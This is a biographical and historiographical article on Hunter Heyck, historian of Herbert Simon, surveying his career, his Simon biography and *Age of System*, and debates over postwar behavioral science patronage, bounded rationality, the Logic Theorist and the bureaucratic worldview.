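# Hunter Heyck, historian of Herbert Simon and postwar social science

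## Education and academic career, 1990 to 2026

Hunter Heyck is a historian of science at the University of Oklahoma who writes about the American human sciences after the Second World War, especially about Herbert Simon, the political scientist and economist who helped found artificial intelligence. Heyck's two books are a biography of Simon (2005) and *Age of System* (2015), a history of postwar social science. Simon spent years studying how people in offices make decisions before he wrote any programs. Heyck asks how the two were related, which makes this work particularly relevant to readers interested in the origins of AI.

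### Simon and his vocabulary

Simon (1916–2001) trained as a political scientist and turned his doctoral dissertation into *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a book about decisions inside organizations. In 1956 he and Allen Newell, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, had the Logic Theorist running, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Many historians count it as the first AI program. According to LittleSis' *Herb Simon (Deceased)*, Simon spent most of his career, from 1949 to 2001, at Carnegie Mellon University, and received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, in 1975. He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978 and, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Herbert A. Simon*, the National Medal of Science in 1986. Although these prizes come from fields whose members seldom read one another, the bookseller Woodslane's description of Heyck's biography presents Simon's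 career as a single project to create a science that would find the limits of human reason and so give reason a larger part in human affairs.

Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for the limits on people's knowledge, time and computing power, which generally prevent them from finding the best option. EBSCO's *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior* explains the 1947 book's central contrast between the "economic man" of theory, who makes the optimal choice, and an "administrative man", who often settles for a satisfactory one. Simon later coined the word "satisficing" for the administrative man's habit of choosing the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one.

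Suppose a city has 400 apartments to let and each viewing takes half a day. Someone determined to find the cheapest acceptable apartment has to see all 400, which takes 200 days. A satisficer sets a limit, say $1,200 a month, and takes the first apartment below it. If one apartment in five meets the limit and they come up in random order, the search takes about five viewings on average, or two and a half days. If the number of apartments doubles, the full search takes 400 days, while the satisficer still needs about five viewings. However, the satisficer may rent an apartment for $1,150 when an equally good one later in the list was available for $1,000.

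An economist can object that this is still optimization if the half-days are counted, because a sensible hunter keeps looking until another viewing would take more time than the likely saving in rent is worth. But to work out that stopping point, the hunter must already know how rents vary across the city, which is part of what the search was meant to reveal, and must then solve a harder problem than the original one. The satisficer needs only the limit, and can raise it to $1,300 if ten viewings turn up nothing. The same argument applies to machines. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it needs rules of thumb about where to look and when to stop. Simon and Newell built such rules, called heuristics, into their programs.

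Heyck's work also uses the term "behavioral sciences" throughout. This was the postwar American name for social sciences that aimed at general, testable and often mathematical theories of human behavior. Philanthropic money contributed a good deal to their rise. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2018), the Carnegie Corporation and the Ford Foundation wanted a new and legitimate kind of knowledge to replace an older social science that was unsystematic in its methods and too inclined toward social reform. Carnegie oversaw the remodeling of the existing Social Science Research Council (SSRC) along behavioral lines, while Ford paid for new institutes and centers. Ford's term caught on even among scholars with no connection to the foundation. It outlasted Ford's funding, which ended in 1957, and competed with "social science" for about two decades before fading in the 1970s.

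### Degrees, posts and two names

Heyck received a BA in history, with distinction and highest honors, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 1990 and a PhD in the history of science, medicine and technology from Johns Hopkins University in 2000. Heyck moved to the University of Oklahoma in 2001, according to the university's *Hunter Heyck* profile, and has stayed there. Johns Hopkins University Press published both of Heyck's books.

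Heyck's promotions are harder to date. An October 2011 author note from a German publisher, Hamburger Edition's *Hunter Heyck*, lists Heyck as associate professor. An undated bookseller's note, Alibris' *Hunter Heyck*, gives the title as associate professor and chair of the Department of the History of Science. SSRC's *Hunter Heyck*, a profile that mentions *Age of System* as already published, lists Heyck as professor and chair. Heyck therefore became chair before being promoted to full professor, which happened after October 2011, and was still chair in 2015 or later. Stephen Weldon, a historian of science and religion, has since become chair, and the University of Oklahoma's *Faculty and Staff* page lists Heyck as professor.

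Heyck published as Hunter Crowther-Heyck until 2006 and as Hunter Heyck from 2008, beginning with a two-part article on Simon and the computer. IsisCB, an online bibliography of the history of science, shows the earlier name on a short reply in the journal *History of Psychology* in 2000, the Simon biography in 2005 and two articles in 2006. It groups all these works under the newer name, but the older one still appears elsewhere. Woodslane and the bibliography of *A “Not Particularly Felicitous” Phrase*, a history of the "behavioral sciences" label, both list the biography as Crowther-Heyck's.

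### Journals, students and engineers

In 2010 Heyck and David Kaiser, a historian of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, edited a Focus section, a set of short essays on a common theme, for *Isis*, the journal of the History of Science Society. The theme was science and the Cold War, and they also wrote the introduction. IsisCB lists seven book reviews by Heyck between 2003 and 2016. Four are of books on the Cold War, including a history of America's experts on the Soviet Union and a history of the military's part in American social research. The earliest is of a book on birth control, abortion and the federal government.

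Heyck's other editorial connection is with *Technology and Culture*, the journal of the Society for the History of Technology (SHOT). In 2020 the journal published "Passing the Baton", a four-page piece by Heyck and two colleagues in the Oklahoma department, Suzanne Moon and Peter Soppelsa. An author note at the Dutch bookseller Donner lists Moon as the journal's editor-in-chief and Soppelsa as its managing editor. The new editor-in-chief was Ruth Oldenziel, whom Vinsel (2019) interviewed about her plans for the journal in *Ruth Oldenziel is the new Editor-in-Chief of Technology & Culture*. The masthead in SHOT's *Technology and Culture* lists her affiliation as Eindhoven University of Technology.

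Oldenziel (2020), in *Editorial*, thanked "Suzanne Moon and her team" for the past decade. The journal averaged 25 research articles a year in its early days and was publishing close to 50 by 2020. Oldenziel credited Moon with wider geographical coverage, attention to early-career scholars, and *Technology's Stories*, a site that offers free work on technology. Heyck's signature beside those of the two editors suggests that Heyck was part of the team. Neither Oldenziel's editorial nor the IsisCB entry for the farewell piece gives Heyck a title, so Heyck's share of the credit is unclear.

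Heyck's fields at Oklahoma are nineteenth- and twentieth-century science, science and social thought, the history of technology, information technology and society, and technology and the environment, a much wider range than the two books cover. The doctoral theses that IsisCB connects with Heyck range wider still. David Steffes wrote in 2008 on the Australian biologist Charles Birch, whose "eco-worldview" combined biology, environmentalism and liberal Christianity. Jared Buss wrote in 2014 on Willy Ley, a German-born popularizer of rocketry and space travel, and on what Buss called the "reenchantment" of science in popular writing. IsisCB does not specify Heyck's role in either thesis, but Heyck most likely supervised them or sat on the committees. The University of Oklahoma later listed Steffes as an academic quality reviewer and assistant professor in a college of doctoral studies.

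In June 2024 the university's Institute for Community and Society Transformation awarded $25,000 to Engineering Just Futures, a program for undergraduates with Heyck as one of its principal investigators. The others were Jacob Pleasants (science education), Moses Olayemi (engineering), Brandon Abbott and Jacquelyn Vadjunec. Its premise was that engineering students at Oklahoma met the social side of their profession in only a few courses, and that only one, a two-credit course most of them took in their second year, covered it prominently.

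Pleasants, Olayemi and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Just Futures*, describe the pilot year. They recruited 12 students in the fall of 2024 and paid each a stipend of $750 a semester, or $18,000 for the full group over two semesters, which is most of a grant of that size. The students attended ten seminars outside the regular curriculum, including one on the social, economic and technological battles over leaf blowers and another on data ethics. They also worked in teams of three with partners outside the classroom. One team tried to make a natural history museum more accessible, and another helped a city sustainability office plan a center for people facing extreme heat and storms. The third worked with artists on AI language models for gallery visitors, and the fourth joined a project to bring autonomous vehicles to a rural community.

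The seminars seem to have gone better than the projects. Students reported that they had learned to take communities' wishes and distrust seriously, to consider several points of view, and to expect side effects from well-meant technology. One mechanical engineering student found that the ordinary curriculum lacked this practical side. The team projects moved slowly, and students complained that they started vaguely and that it was hard to find times to meet. This evidence is early and weak. The program's own leaders collected it through questionnaires and interviews with a small group of students who had applied to join, they had no comparison group, and they had only just finished the final interviews when they wrote the paper. Heyck did not sign the paper, and it does not separate the individual leaders' contributions, so it is better evidence about the program than about Heyck's teaching.

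### The book in progress

Heyck is now writing a social and cultural survey of the history of technology for a broader audience. The SSRC profile and the University of Oklahoma profile that records the 2024 grant both give its working title as *Artifice: Creating a Chosen World*, and the Oklahoma profile lists it as a "manuscript in progress". A later version of the Oklahoma profile changes the title to *Technology and Society from Gutenberg to AI* but describes the project in almost the same words, so the new title is weak evidence of any change of plan. The period it names, from the fifteenth-century printing press to the present, is much longer than any Heyck has covered before. It ends with artificial intelligence, which Heyck's biography of Simon covered as part of Simon's career.

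## Writings on the mind, the computer and Herbert Simon, 1999 to 2008

Heyck's first article was about the psychologist George Miller (1920–2012), a founder of cognitive science, the joint study of thinking by psychologists, linguists and computer scientists. IsisCB lists it as "George A. Miller, language, and the computer metaphor of mind", published in *History of Psychology* in 1999. Heyck's work on Simon began with a dissertation in 2000.

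### George Miller and the computer metaphor

When Miller began his career in the 1940s, most American experimental psychologists were behaviorists, who studied observable behavior and rejected talk of thoughts, plans and goals as unscientific. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recalled that psychologists could not join the new science of thinking until they had given up behaviorism.

In his research on language, Miller found that people recognize words more easily in grammatical, sensible sentences. If a listener hears the same blurred recording of "bread" after "she cut a slice of" and then among unrelated words, the advantage in the first case must come from what the listener already knows about English and food. A computer also stores information, recodes it and applies rules to it, and engineers can inspect every step. Psychologists could therefore use it as a model of stored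 knowledge without seeming to bring back the soul.

Miller's circle took up this idea long before they made much use of computers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which Miller wrote with two colleagues in 1960, was so close to Newell and Simon's work that Newell and Simon accused them of stealing it. Yet the Harvard center that Miller co-founded was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. Its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–1966, and 56 of those went to debugging and maintenance. The word "metaphor" in Heyck's title suits Miller's circle well but Simon less well, since he objected when Gigerenzer and Goldstein applied it to him. Simon considered a program that simulated human thought to be a psychological theory, as much a theory as the equations of physics.

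Christopher Green, a psychologist at York University in Canada, criticized Heyck's article, and Heyck answered in 2000 with "Mystery and Meaning" in *History of Psychology*. Green had earlier defended cognitive science against the psychologist Fergus Craik, who thought its practitioners were rationalists who tried to settle questions about the mind by reasoning alone and would have to return to experiments. Green (1994) replied that the field was already scientific and was correcting an imbalance.

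### The sciences of choice and control

Heyck's biography, *Herbert A. Simon: The Bounds of Reason in Modern America*, grew out of his dissertation, "Herbert Simon, organization man". *Book Review, LIS 810 (Uncovering Information Labor)* (Gibbens, 2007), a long review written for a university course, quotes from the biography's conclusion. Heyck writes that he began as an "instinctive supporter" of Simon's economics and a critic of his psychology and political science, but came to accept Simon after learning about his political beliefs. These included equal rights, a federal government that actively supported those rights, and stewardship of the earth's resources.

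The biography connects Simon's early research on city government with his later programs through what Heyck calls the sciences of choice and the sciences of control. The sciences of choice study how individuals decide. An economist in this tradition might ask which of two apartments a tenant will take, given the rents and the tenant's preferences. The sciences of control study how surroundings and organizations shape what people do, so a researcher in that tradition might ask why the tenant heard about only two apartments.

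Simon met both at the University of Chicago, where he enrolled in 1933. He had planned to study economics and "harden" it with mathematics, but Spender (2024) reports in *Simon and Knight* that Simon switched to political science when he learned that he would have to take accounting. Heyck's second chapter describes the Chicago political scientists' preoccupation with control, by which they meant expert public administration under a representative government. The third chapter covers mathematics and logic. Gibbens places these under control too, probably by mistake, since Gibbens also describes the contrast between control and choice as the book's main theme.

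The economist Henry Schultz showed Simon what mathematics could do in the social sciences, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap taught him about logic and scientific method, and Nicolas Rashevsky introduced him to the mathematics of biological systems. Heyck describes a letter in which Simon praised Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language* but criticized him for valuing formal coherence above agreement with the facts.

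Simon brought choice and control together in the study of administration. As a student he wrote a paper on how Milwaukee's city government divided scarce money among competing purposes. He decided the economists' method of maximizing utility "was hopeless" for such budget problems, because the managers he observed took last year's budget and adjusted it a little. Spender explains that Simon came to treat the premises of a decision as the basic unit of study. Reasoning can begin only after someone has supplied goals and facts about the situation.

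Suppose a parks manager has $50,000 to spend. If the city council asks her to serve as many children as possible and her office sends her attendance figures, she may well build another playground. If the council asks for safety and the office sends her injury reports, she may replace the old swings instead. She makes the choice herself in both cases, but the organization shapes it by supplying the premises. Bounded rationality gives the organization this power, because she has too little time and knowledge to check every premise.

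If a decision is a process that turns premises into a choice, a researcher can try to write that process as instructions for a computer. In its description of the biography, Woodslane calls the result "systems science", a new field that joined the sciences of choice and control. Simon built models of human problem-solving and applied them to business management, artificial intelligence and the design of complex social and technical systems.

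Cohen-Cole (2007), in *Cybernetics and the machinery of rationality*, reviewed Heyck's biography of Simon alongside two other books. One was a life of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The other was Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams*, a history of how economics became what Mirowski calls a "cyborg science".

### Sources and reviews of the biography

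The biography's notes and bibliography fill pages 339 to 409, about a sixth of the volume, according to Texas A&M University's library catalog. Heyck's evidence includes Simon's letters, such as the one to Carnap, and colleagues' memories of him. One colleague recalled being amazed on a car trip by Simon's compulsion to invent and solve problems. Heyck used the story to argue that scholars should grant others the same noble motives they claim for themselves, and examine their own motives as closely as they examine others'. Gibbens found this digression self-pitying, since professors have one of the most privileged jobs in the world.

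Gibbens read reviews of Heyck's book in four journals, among them *Public Administration Review* and *Technology and Culture*, and found them friendly. The reviewers praised Heyck's account of the schools of thought around Simon. Some wanted more about Simon's personal life, and some wanted a firmer judgment on whether his lifelong faith in planning and modeling was justified. Mary Furner (2006) reviewed the book for *Business History Review*.

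Gibbens's main complaint is that the biography never discusses the effects of Simon's research on society. Gibbens infers from this omission that Heyck doubts technology can bring about social progress. The inference is weak, because an author may omit a subject just to limit a book's scope, and Heyck's sympathy for Simon's politics suggests the opposite. The complaint about coverage is stronger, because the book is organized around Simon's life up to the late 1960s. Gibbens refers readers to Simon's autobiography, *Models of My Life*, for his work on federal advisory committees and his visits to China and the Soviet Union.

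### The dispute over Frank Knight

Frank Knight headed Chicago's economics department when Simon arrived, but the biography does not treat him as an influence. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they cannot know them. Simon's idea of bounded rationality may derive from Knight's work. Spender argues that Knight's influence was "formative, though backhanded" because much of Simon's thinking was a reaction to Knight's, whether or not Simon realized it.

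Simon and Knight moved in the same circles. Simon read Knight's book for his doctorate, attended lectures by Henry Simons, one of Knight's star students, and studied alongside two others, Milton Friedman and George Stigler. Knight wrote a good deal about the distinction between facts and values, which Simon made central to his dissertation. But Spender finds no evidence that the two ever dealt with each other in person. *Administrative Behavior* has only four cursory footnotes to Knight's book, and Simon's autobiography does not mention him.

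Spender calls the chapter speculative. It uses Simon's quarrels with scholars whose thinking was closer to Knight's to identify where Simon and Knight differed. But Simon had other sources for the ideas in question. Carnap's philosophy also separated facts from values. As a schoolboy, Simon had read books from the library of his uncle Harold Merkel, a student of the economist John R. Commons, and learned that some economists already attacked the assumption of perfect rationality. Spender cites Heyck's biography for the information about Merkel.

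Simon's idea of bounded rationality also covers cases, such as chess, that Knight's distinction does not. Chess involves no uncertainty in Knight's sense, because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board, yet no player can calculate the best move in most positions. Heyck's judgment therefore seems safer, although lecture notes or letters in which Simon argued with Knight's ideas could overturn it.

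### An interdisciplinary school at Carnegie

At Carnegie, Simon joined the new business school, the Graduate School of Industrial Administration (GSIA). Heyck's 2006 article, "Herbert Simon and the GSIA: Building an Interdisciplinary Community", treats the school as a case of building such a community. Marchionatti (2024), in *Economics at the Graduate School of Industrial Administration (GSIA) in Pittsburgh*, also credits Simon with making the school an interdisciplinary research institution. The school's members contributed to behavioral economics, theories of the firm, and operations research (the mathematical study of how to run complex operations).

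*Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* examines a computer model of a business from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Simon's colleagues Richard Cyert and James March, and compares the model's verbal description with its flow charts and code. The model firm has a memory and routines, and it adjusts its aspirations. This last feature is close to satisficing, since a firm that keeps missing its profit target can lower the target instead of searching forever. The paper suggests that the school's interdisciplinary culture helped produce the model, but says historians can hardly prove it.

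Simon met more resistance in Carnegie's psychology department. Heyck describes in the biography how Simon lobbied to force the department to restructure its graduate program. From about 1961, Simon, Newell and a colleague had federal money to simulate thinking on computers, and they tried to recruit younger psychologists by telling them that this was the future of the field. Simon told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that most of them "did not become believers" and stayed as close to behaviorism as they dared. But he estimated that Carnegie had two or three times as many researchers in the new psychology in 1979 as in about 1973. It was probably easier to build such a community in a new business school than in a department whose members already had their own methods.

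### Computer, organization and mind

In *Defining the Computer*, Heyck (2008) returns to the link between Simon's two careers. He argues that Simon understood the computer, the organization and the individual mind as "species of the genus information processor". Each takes in, stores and transforms symbols. Simon hoped this definition would help solve the problems of choice and control in complex systems. The first part of the article covers Simon's work before he came to computing. The second covers his computer science in the 1950s and adds that the three seemed alike to him because they were "both organisms and bureaucracies". An organism adapts to its surroundings, while a bureaucracy divides a large task into smaller ones and hands them down through its ranks.

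Other pioneers compared people and computers differently. The mathematician John von Neumann compared the computer with the brain, and its vacuum tubes with nerve cells. Alan Turing thought these similarities in hardware were superficial and asked how far a computer could imitate a mind. Simon also ignored the hardware, but he used programs to explain how people think.

A fire department shows what a bureaucracy and a program might have in common. Suppose a city wants to reduce its losses from fire. The fire chief has no single routine for this, so she splits the goal into preventing fires and putting them out faster. She gives prevention to the head of inspections, who splits it again and sends an inspector to check the restaurant kitchens on 20 streets. The inspector has a checklist for kitchens, so the splitting stops there, and the inspector reports the results back up the ranks.

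The Logic Theorist, the theorem-proving program of 1956, also worked back from a goal to something it could already do. To prove "if p, then p", the program first looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that it can turn into this statement by substituting one expression for another. If it finds none, it looks for a known statement that supplies one step of the proof. One axiom yields "if p, then (p or p)", which leaves the smaller problem of proving "if (p or p), then p". This is a case of another axiom, so the program joins the two steps to complete the proof.

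Newell, Simon and Shaw tried the Logic Theorist on the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and it proved 38 of them. Trying every possible proof in order would eventually have proved all 52, but it would have taken impossibly long. The Logic Theorist instead used rules of thumb to pick promising steps and accepted the first proof it found, as a satisficer takes the first apartment that is good enough.

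In this comparison, Heyck makes only the historical claim that Simon saw offices and programs as the same kind of thing. The fire department is an illustration, and it matches the program imperfectly. The chief needs both halves of her plan to work, while the Logic Theorist could finish a proof by solving any one of the smaller problems on its list. Her staff can work at the same time, while the program took one step at a time. Inspectors may also care more about their own bureau than about the city's fires. Simon told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that current theory neglected such loyalty to groups, which he considered a major part of any explanation of organizations.

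For a short time, the Logic Theorist was an organization of people. Carnegie Mellon University dates the program to December 1955, before it ran on a machine. Newell and Simon tested it by giving each part to a person, including Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compare this with the work of Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer who organized the calculation of huge mathematical tables during the French Revolution. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis formed a middle rank, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did the additions and subtractions. Prony's system inspired Charles Babbage to design calculating machines. Simon already knew about Prony, but he wrote that he had never thought of the parallel and was delighted by it.

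Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the computer a larger part in the origin of Simon's theory than Heyck does. They argue that scientists often turn their tools into theories. Simon learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. In his reply, Simon agreed that the computer was "the crucial new thing", but added that only people already trying to describe humans as information processors could have seen how to use it this way. He traced that interest to the studies of organizations at Carnegie and to a large experiment on an Air Force early warning station, run at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military.

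This is strong support for Heyck's account, although Simon was writing some four decades after the events and liked to stress the continuity of his work. Heyck's account explains Simon's path to artificial intelligence better than it explains the field as a whole. Simon acknowledged that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of AI, had independently arrived at the idea of using computers to model symbolic processes, but he thought they had missed heuristic search because they took formal logic as their model. Heuristic search also had a second source, since Newell had studied with George Pólya, a mathematician who worked on rules of thumb for solving mathematical problems.

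Simon's critics objected to comparing the mind to a machine at all. In 1957 he told the Operations Research Society of America that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to apply such words to machines without defining them. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they apply the words to human beings. In the same speech Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on speed of calculation instead of the strategies of human experts. Two information processors can evidently solve the same problem in very different ways, so psychologists can learn less about how people think from classing the mind with the computer than Simon had hoped.

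## Writings on postwar American social science, 2006 to 2022

Simon raised money and built institutions as well as theories, as did many of his contemporaries. A year after his biography of Simon, Heyck wrote about the people who funded them in "Patrons of the Revolution: Ideals and Institutions in Postwar Behavioral Science" (2006). *Tangled Loops* (Isaac, 2009) cites the article when describing a new kind of scholar, who wore a suit, sat on committees, won grants and promoted interdisciplinary research. Isaac's examples are Simon and the Harvard sociologist Talcott Parsons.

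### Who paid for the behavioral sciences

Heyck distinguishes two postwar patronage systems. In the first, which grew out of the Second World War, the armed services and a few large foundations supplied the money, and their officers worked closely with a small circle of scholars to decide what to support. They liked research that crossed disciplines, used mathematics and began from a practical problem. The second system developed from the late 1950s, as civilian federal agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Mental Health became more important. These agencies relied on panels of specialists, who tended to judge a proposal by the standards of their own discipline. Heyck connects the boldest interdisciplinary projects with the first system and a return to the separate disciplines with the second.

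The Ford Foundation's Behavioral Sciences Program is an example of the first system. It spent about $24 million between 1951 and 1957, according to Hauptmann's *The Constitution of Behavioralism* (2009). Donald Marquis, the psychologist who planned it, worried that people associated "social science" with social reform and socialism. He wanted social scientists to act more like physicians, who diagnose particular malfunctions and have no program for rebuilding society. Ford began with large grants that universities had not asked for. The University of California, Berkeley received $300,000 in 1950 and did not begin to spend it for eight years, while its social scientists worried that Ford would take the money back.

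Most of the program's money went to psychologists and sociologists, and its officers considered political science backward. Hauptmann nevertheless argues that Ford changed political science through a "ripple effect". Scholars who wanted outside money learned to present their work as interdisciplinary, and universities began to judge fields by their chances of winning grants. Ford also paid for summer training in mathematics, and the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom were among those invited to the first workshop. In *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science* (2012), Hauptmann adds that Ford encouraged the behavioral approach when few political scientists had adopted it.

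Jefferson Pooley argues in *A “Not Particularly Felicitous” Phrase* that the Ford Foundation named a movement that was already under way. Many social scientists had come home from war service enthusiastic about teamwork and quantitative methods. Pooley also corrects Heyck's biography of Simon, which traced the term "behavioral sciences" to the psychologist James Grier Miller's plans at Chicago in the late 1940s. The political scientist Arthur Bentley had used "behavioral science" in 1935, and the Yale psychologist Clark Hull was using it by 1940. Marquis had belonged to Hull's circle and probably picked up the term there.

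Yale also offers an early test of Heyck's argument. In 1929 the Rockefeller Foundation gave the university $4.5 million over ten years for an Institute of Human Relations, which was supposed to unite the study of human behavior. The plan failed because the money went directly to individual departments and programs, and senior scholars showed little interest in working together. In 1935 the institute put its budget under a single director, and Hull then led a joint effort to build a unified theory. This supports Heyck, since the terms of a grant evidently mattered as well as its size. But the case shows that a foundation was paying for interdisciplinary science well before the war.

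The NSF's budget shows how fast the second system grew. Zampieri and Bortolini (2022) report in *Finding Sociology in Its Funding?* that the social sciences received $600,000 of a $16.3 million research budget in 1958. Their NSF funding rose from $2.2 million in 1960 to $15.3 million in 1969. The NSF continued to prefer work that resembled natural science, which may be why Solovey, in *Shaky Foundations*, treats the military, Ford and the NSF as parts of a single new patronage system. A historian interested in the scientific standing of social research will see continuity between Ford and the NSF, but Heyck's division into two systems is more useful for explaining why interdisciplinary research flourished and then lost ground.

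### The Organizational Revolution

Patronage can explain why a style of research spread, but not why researchers found it convincing. Heyck offers an answer in *The Organizational Revolution and the Human Sciences* (2014). Between about 1920 and 1970, researchers came to see everything they studied as a system, and they defined each system by its structure instead of its components. For example, a telephone company may replace every operator and most of its equipment over twenty years, yet it remains the same company as long as the same kinds of parts stand in the same relations.

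Heyck links this outlook to the Organizational Revolution, the rise of large, bureaucratic organizations in American life. These organizations gave researchers new problems and new patrons, along with technologies of communication and control that Heyck calls "tools to think with". Researchers who learned from the new machines and offices also helped to redesign them.

Chester Barnard, Heyck's first case, ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), he defined an organization as a system of coordinated activities, so that people belong to it only through what they contribute. He also argued that an order has authority only if its recipient accepts it. If a manager asks a clerk to file invoices by date instead of by name, the clerk complies without a thought, because the request falls within what Barnard called the "zone of indifference". The same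 clerk may well refuse to move to another city at the same salary. An executive therefore has to keep communication open and give people reasons to cooperate. Simon built on these ideas in *Administrative Behavior*, and Barnard wrote the foreword.

The mathematician Warren Weaver directed the natural sciences program at the Rockefeller Foundation, so he was a patron as well as a theorist. He wrote an essay to explain Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication to general readers. Shannon measured information by how uncertain the receiver is before a message arrives. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

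H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A report on the toss of a fair coin carries one bit of information. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the average falls to about 0.47 bits, because the receiver can usually guess the result. The word "heads" is the same in both cases, but the measure depends on the messages the sender might have sent. It therefore describes a whole system of communication and cannot be calculated from a single message.

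In "Science and Complexity" (1948), Weaver sorted scientific problems by their structure. Physicists first mastered problems with very few variables, such as how the pressure of a gas changes with its volume. They then learned to use statistics for problems with enormous numbers of variables, such as the motions of the gas's molecules, where individual differences average out. Between these lay problems of "organized complexity", which involve a moderate number of closely connected parts. In a city's economy, for example, an analyst cannot treat banks, factories and households one at a time, and averaging them would erase the connections that matter. Weaver hoped that computers and mixed research teams like those of the war would make such problems solvable.

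The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor each directed the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's sponsor of long-range research. Licklider had kept a record of his working day and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to preparation, such as looking things up and plotting graphs. In 1960 he proposed a "symbiosis" in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. Eight years later, he and Taylor described computers as a means of communication. They thought people discussing a project each have a mental model of it, and that many misunderstandings come from differences between the models. If the participants can see and change a shared model on a screen, they can find and correct the differences. Taylor had already started the project that became the ARPANET, the forerunner of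 the internet, so this theory about people and machines helped shape a new technology.

These cases show clearly how ideas moved between organizations, machines and theories, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary professors of sociology or economics. Barnard was an executive, Weaver was a foundation officer, and Licklider and Taylor ran a research program, so all of them were unusually close to large organizations.

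### The Cold War as a rival explanation

Heyck's starting date of about 1920 also challenges a common explanation of postwar social science. *Cold War Social Science* (2012), a collection that includes Heyck's chapter "Producing Reason", examines how the field's rapid growth depended on its entanglement with the Cold War. But Barnard published his book years before the Cold War, so it cannot have produced his view of organizations.

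Historians disagree about whether "Cold War social science" is a useful category. In *Critically Rethinking Cold War Social Science*, Schrader reports historian Audra Wolfe's view that it is, because political leaders of the time credited science and social science with "nearly superhuman" powers. Critics reply that the label assumes military and political aims distorted research, when this is what needs explaining. They add that the archives show little correspondence between a study's funder and its findings.

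Schrader keeps the category but explains it differently. He draws on the sociologist George Steinmetz, who connects postwar research methods with Fordism, an economy of mass production, stable demand and wages that rose with productivity. In such a regular society, social scientists could plausibly look for universal laws of the form "if A, then B". Schrader complains that historians of Cold War research neglect this link between methods and economic life. He does not mention Heyck, but Heyck makes much the same argument, with large organizations in place of Fordism.

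*The Human Sciences in Cold War America* (Isaac, 2007) asked historians to connect postwar research with developments between the wars and to treat the Cold War as less all-encompassing. Heyck's 2014 article does this, and its account explains the origins of systems thinking better than the Cold War does. The Cold War better explains the scale of the research, since Pooley finds that military and State Department money for social science grew substantially as tensions rose in the late 1940s. Focusing on the Cold War also draws attention beyond the United States. A later volume, *Cold War Social Science*, follows people, money and ideas across national borders, while Heyck's account concentrates on American organizations.

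### High modern social science

*Age of System* (2015) combines these arguments about patrons and organizations in a history of what Heyck calls high modern social science, which flourished from the 1950s to the early 1970s. In a 2016 review, *System and Interdisciplinarity in Historical Perspective*, Bryson explains that Heyck sees this social science as an example of a wider "bureaucratic worldview". People who held this view saw societies, organisms, machines and even some of the inanimate world as complex hierarchical systems. They thought living things, and the organizations and devices people build, pursue goals and adapt to their surroundings. They studied such systems by building models in mathematics and other formal languages.

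Bryson lists six features of the bureaucratic worldview, and a city bus service can illustrate all of them. A "behavioral-functional" analyst identifies each part by what it does to keep the system coordinated and in balance. The dispatcher is whoever keeps the buses evenly spaced, whether a computer or a person with a radio. The analyst also uses instrumental reason, finding good means to a given end. If the city wants no one to wait more than ten minutes, the analyst looks for the cheapest timetable that achieves this and leaves others to ask whether the money should go to schools instead.

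The "universal man" appears in the analyst's model of the passengers, where the analyst assumes that a nurse in Boston and a student in Dallas choose their routes by the same mental process and differ only in their information and circumstances. Communication and information matter because the dispatcher can correct a gap between buses only after hearing about it. If the report arrives twenty minutes late, the correction may make the gap worse.

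"Analytic realism" is the view that a scientist's abstractions can describe real relationships that nobody can see or touch. For example, the interval between two buses is not part of either bus, but a waiting passenger has good reason to believe it is real. "Weak holism" means that the higher levels of a system coordinate and unify the lower ones. A bus network's control room coordinates many separate trips into a dependable service, but the service still consists of drivers, passengers and buses.

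In Bryson's summary, this worldview spread through all the main social sciences. It appeared in psychology as the cognitive approach, in economics as macroeconomics (the study of the economy as a whole), and in political science as the behavioral revolution. Sociologists and anthropologists adopted structural-functional theories, which explain a custom or institution by its part in maintaining a society.

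Heyck gives particular attention to modernization theory, rational choice theory and modeling. Modernization theorists held that traditional societies would develop along broadly similar lines into modern ones. The economist Walt Rostow, who later advised President Lyndon Johnson on national security, described five stages from traditional society to mass consumption. Modernization theorists treated a country as a system in which factories, schools, cities and political institutions change together. They also relied on the universal man, assuming that people in any country would respond to modern conditions in much the same way. Schrader points out that the theory both justified and guided American development policy in poorer countries. Heyck had already written about modernity in an essay for a German volume on the Cold War, "Die Moderne in der amerikanischen Sozialwissenschaft". IsisCB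 dates the essay to 2011.

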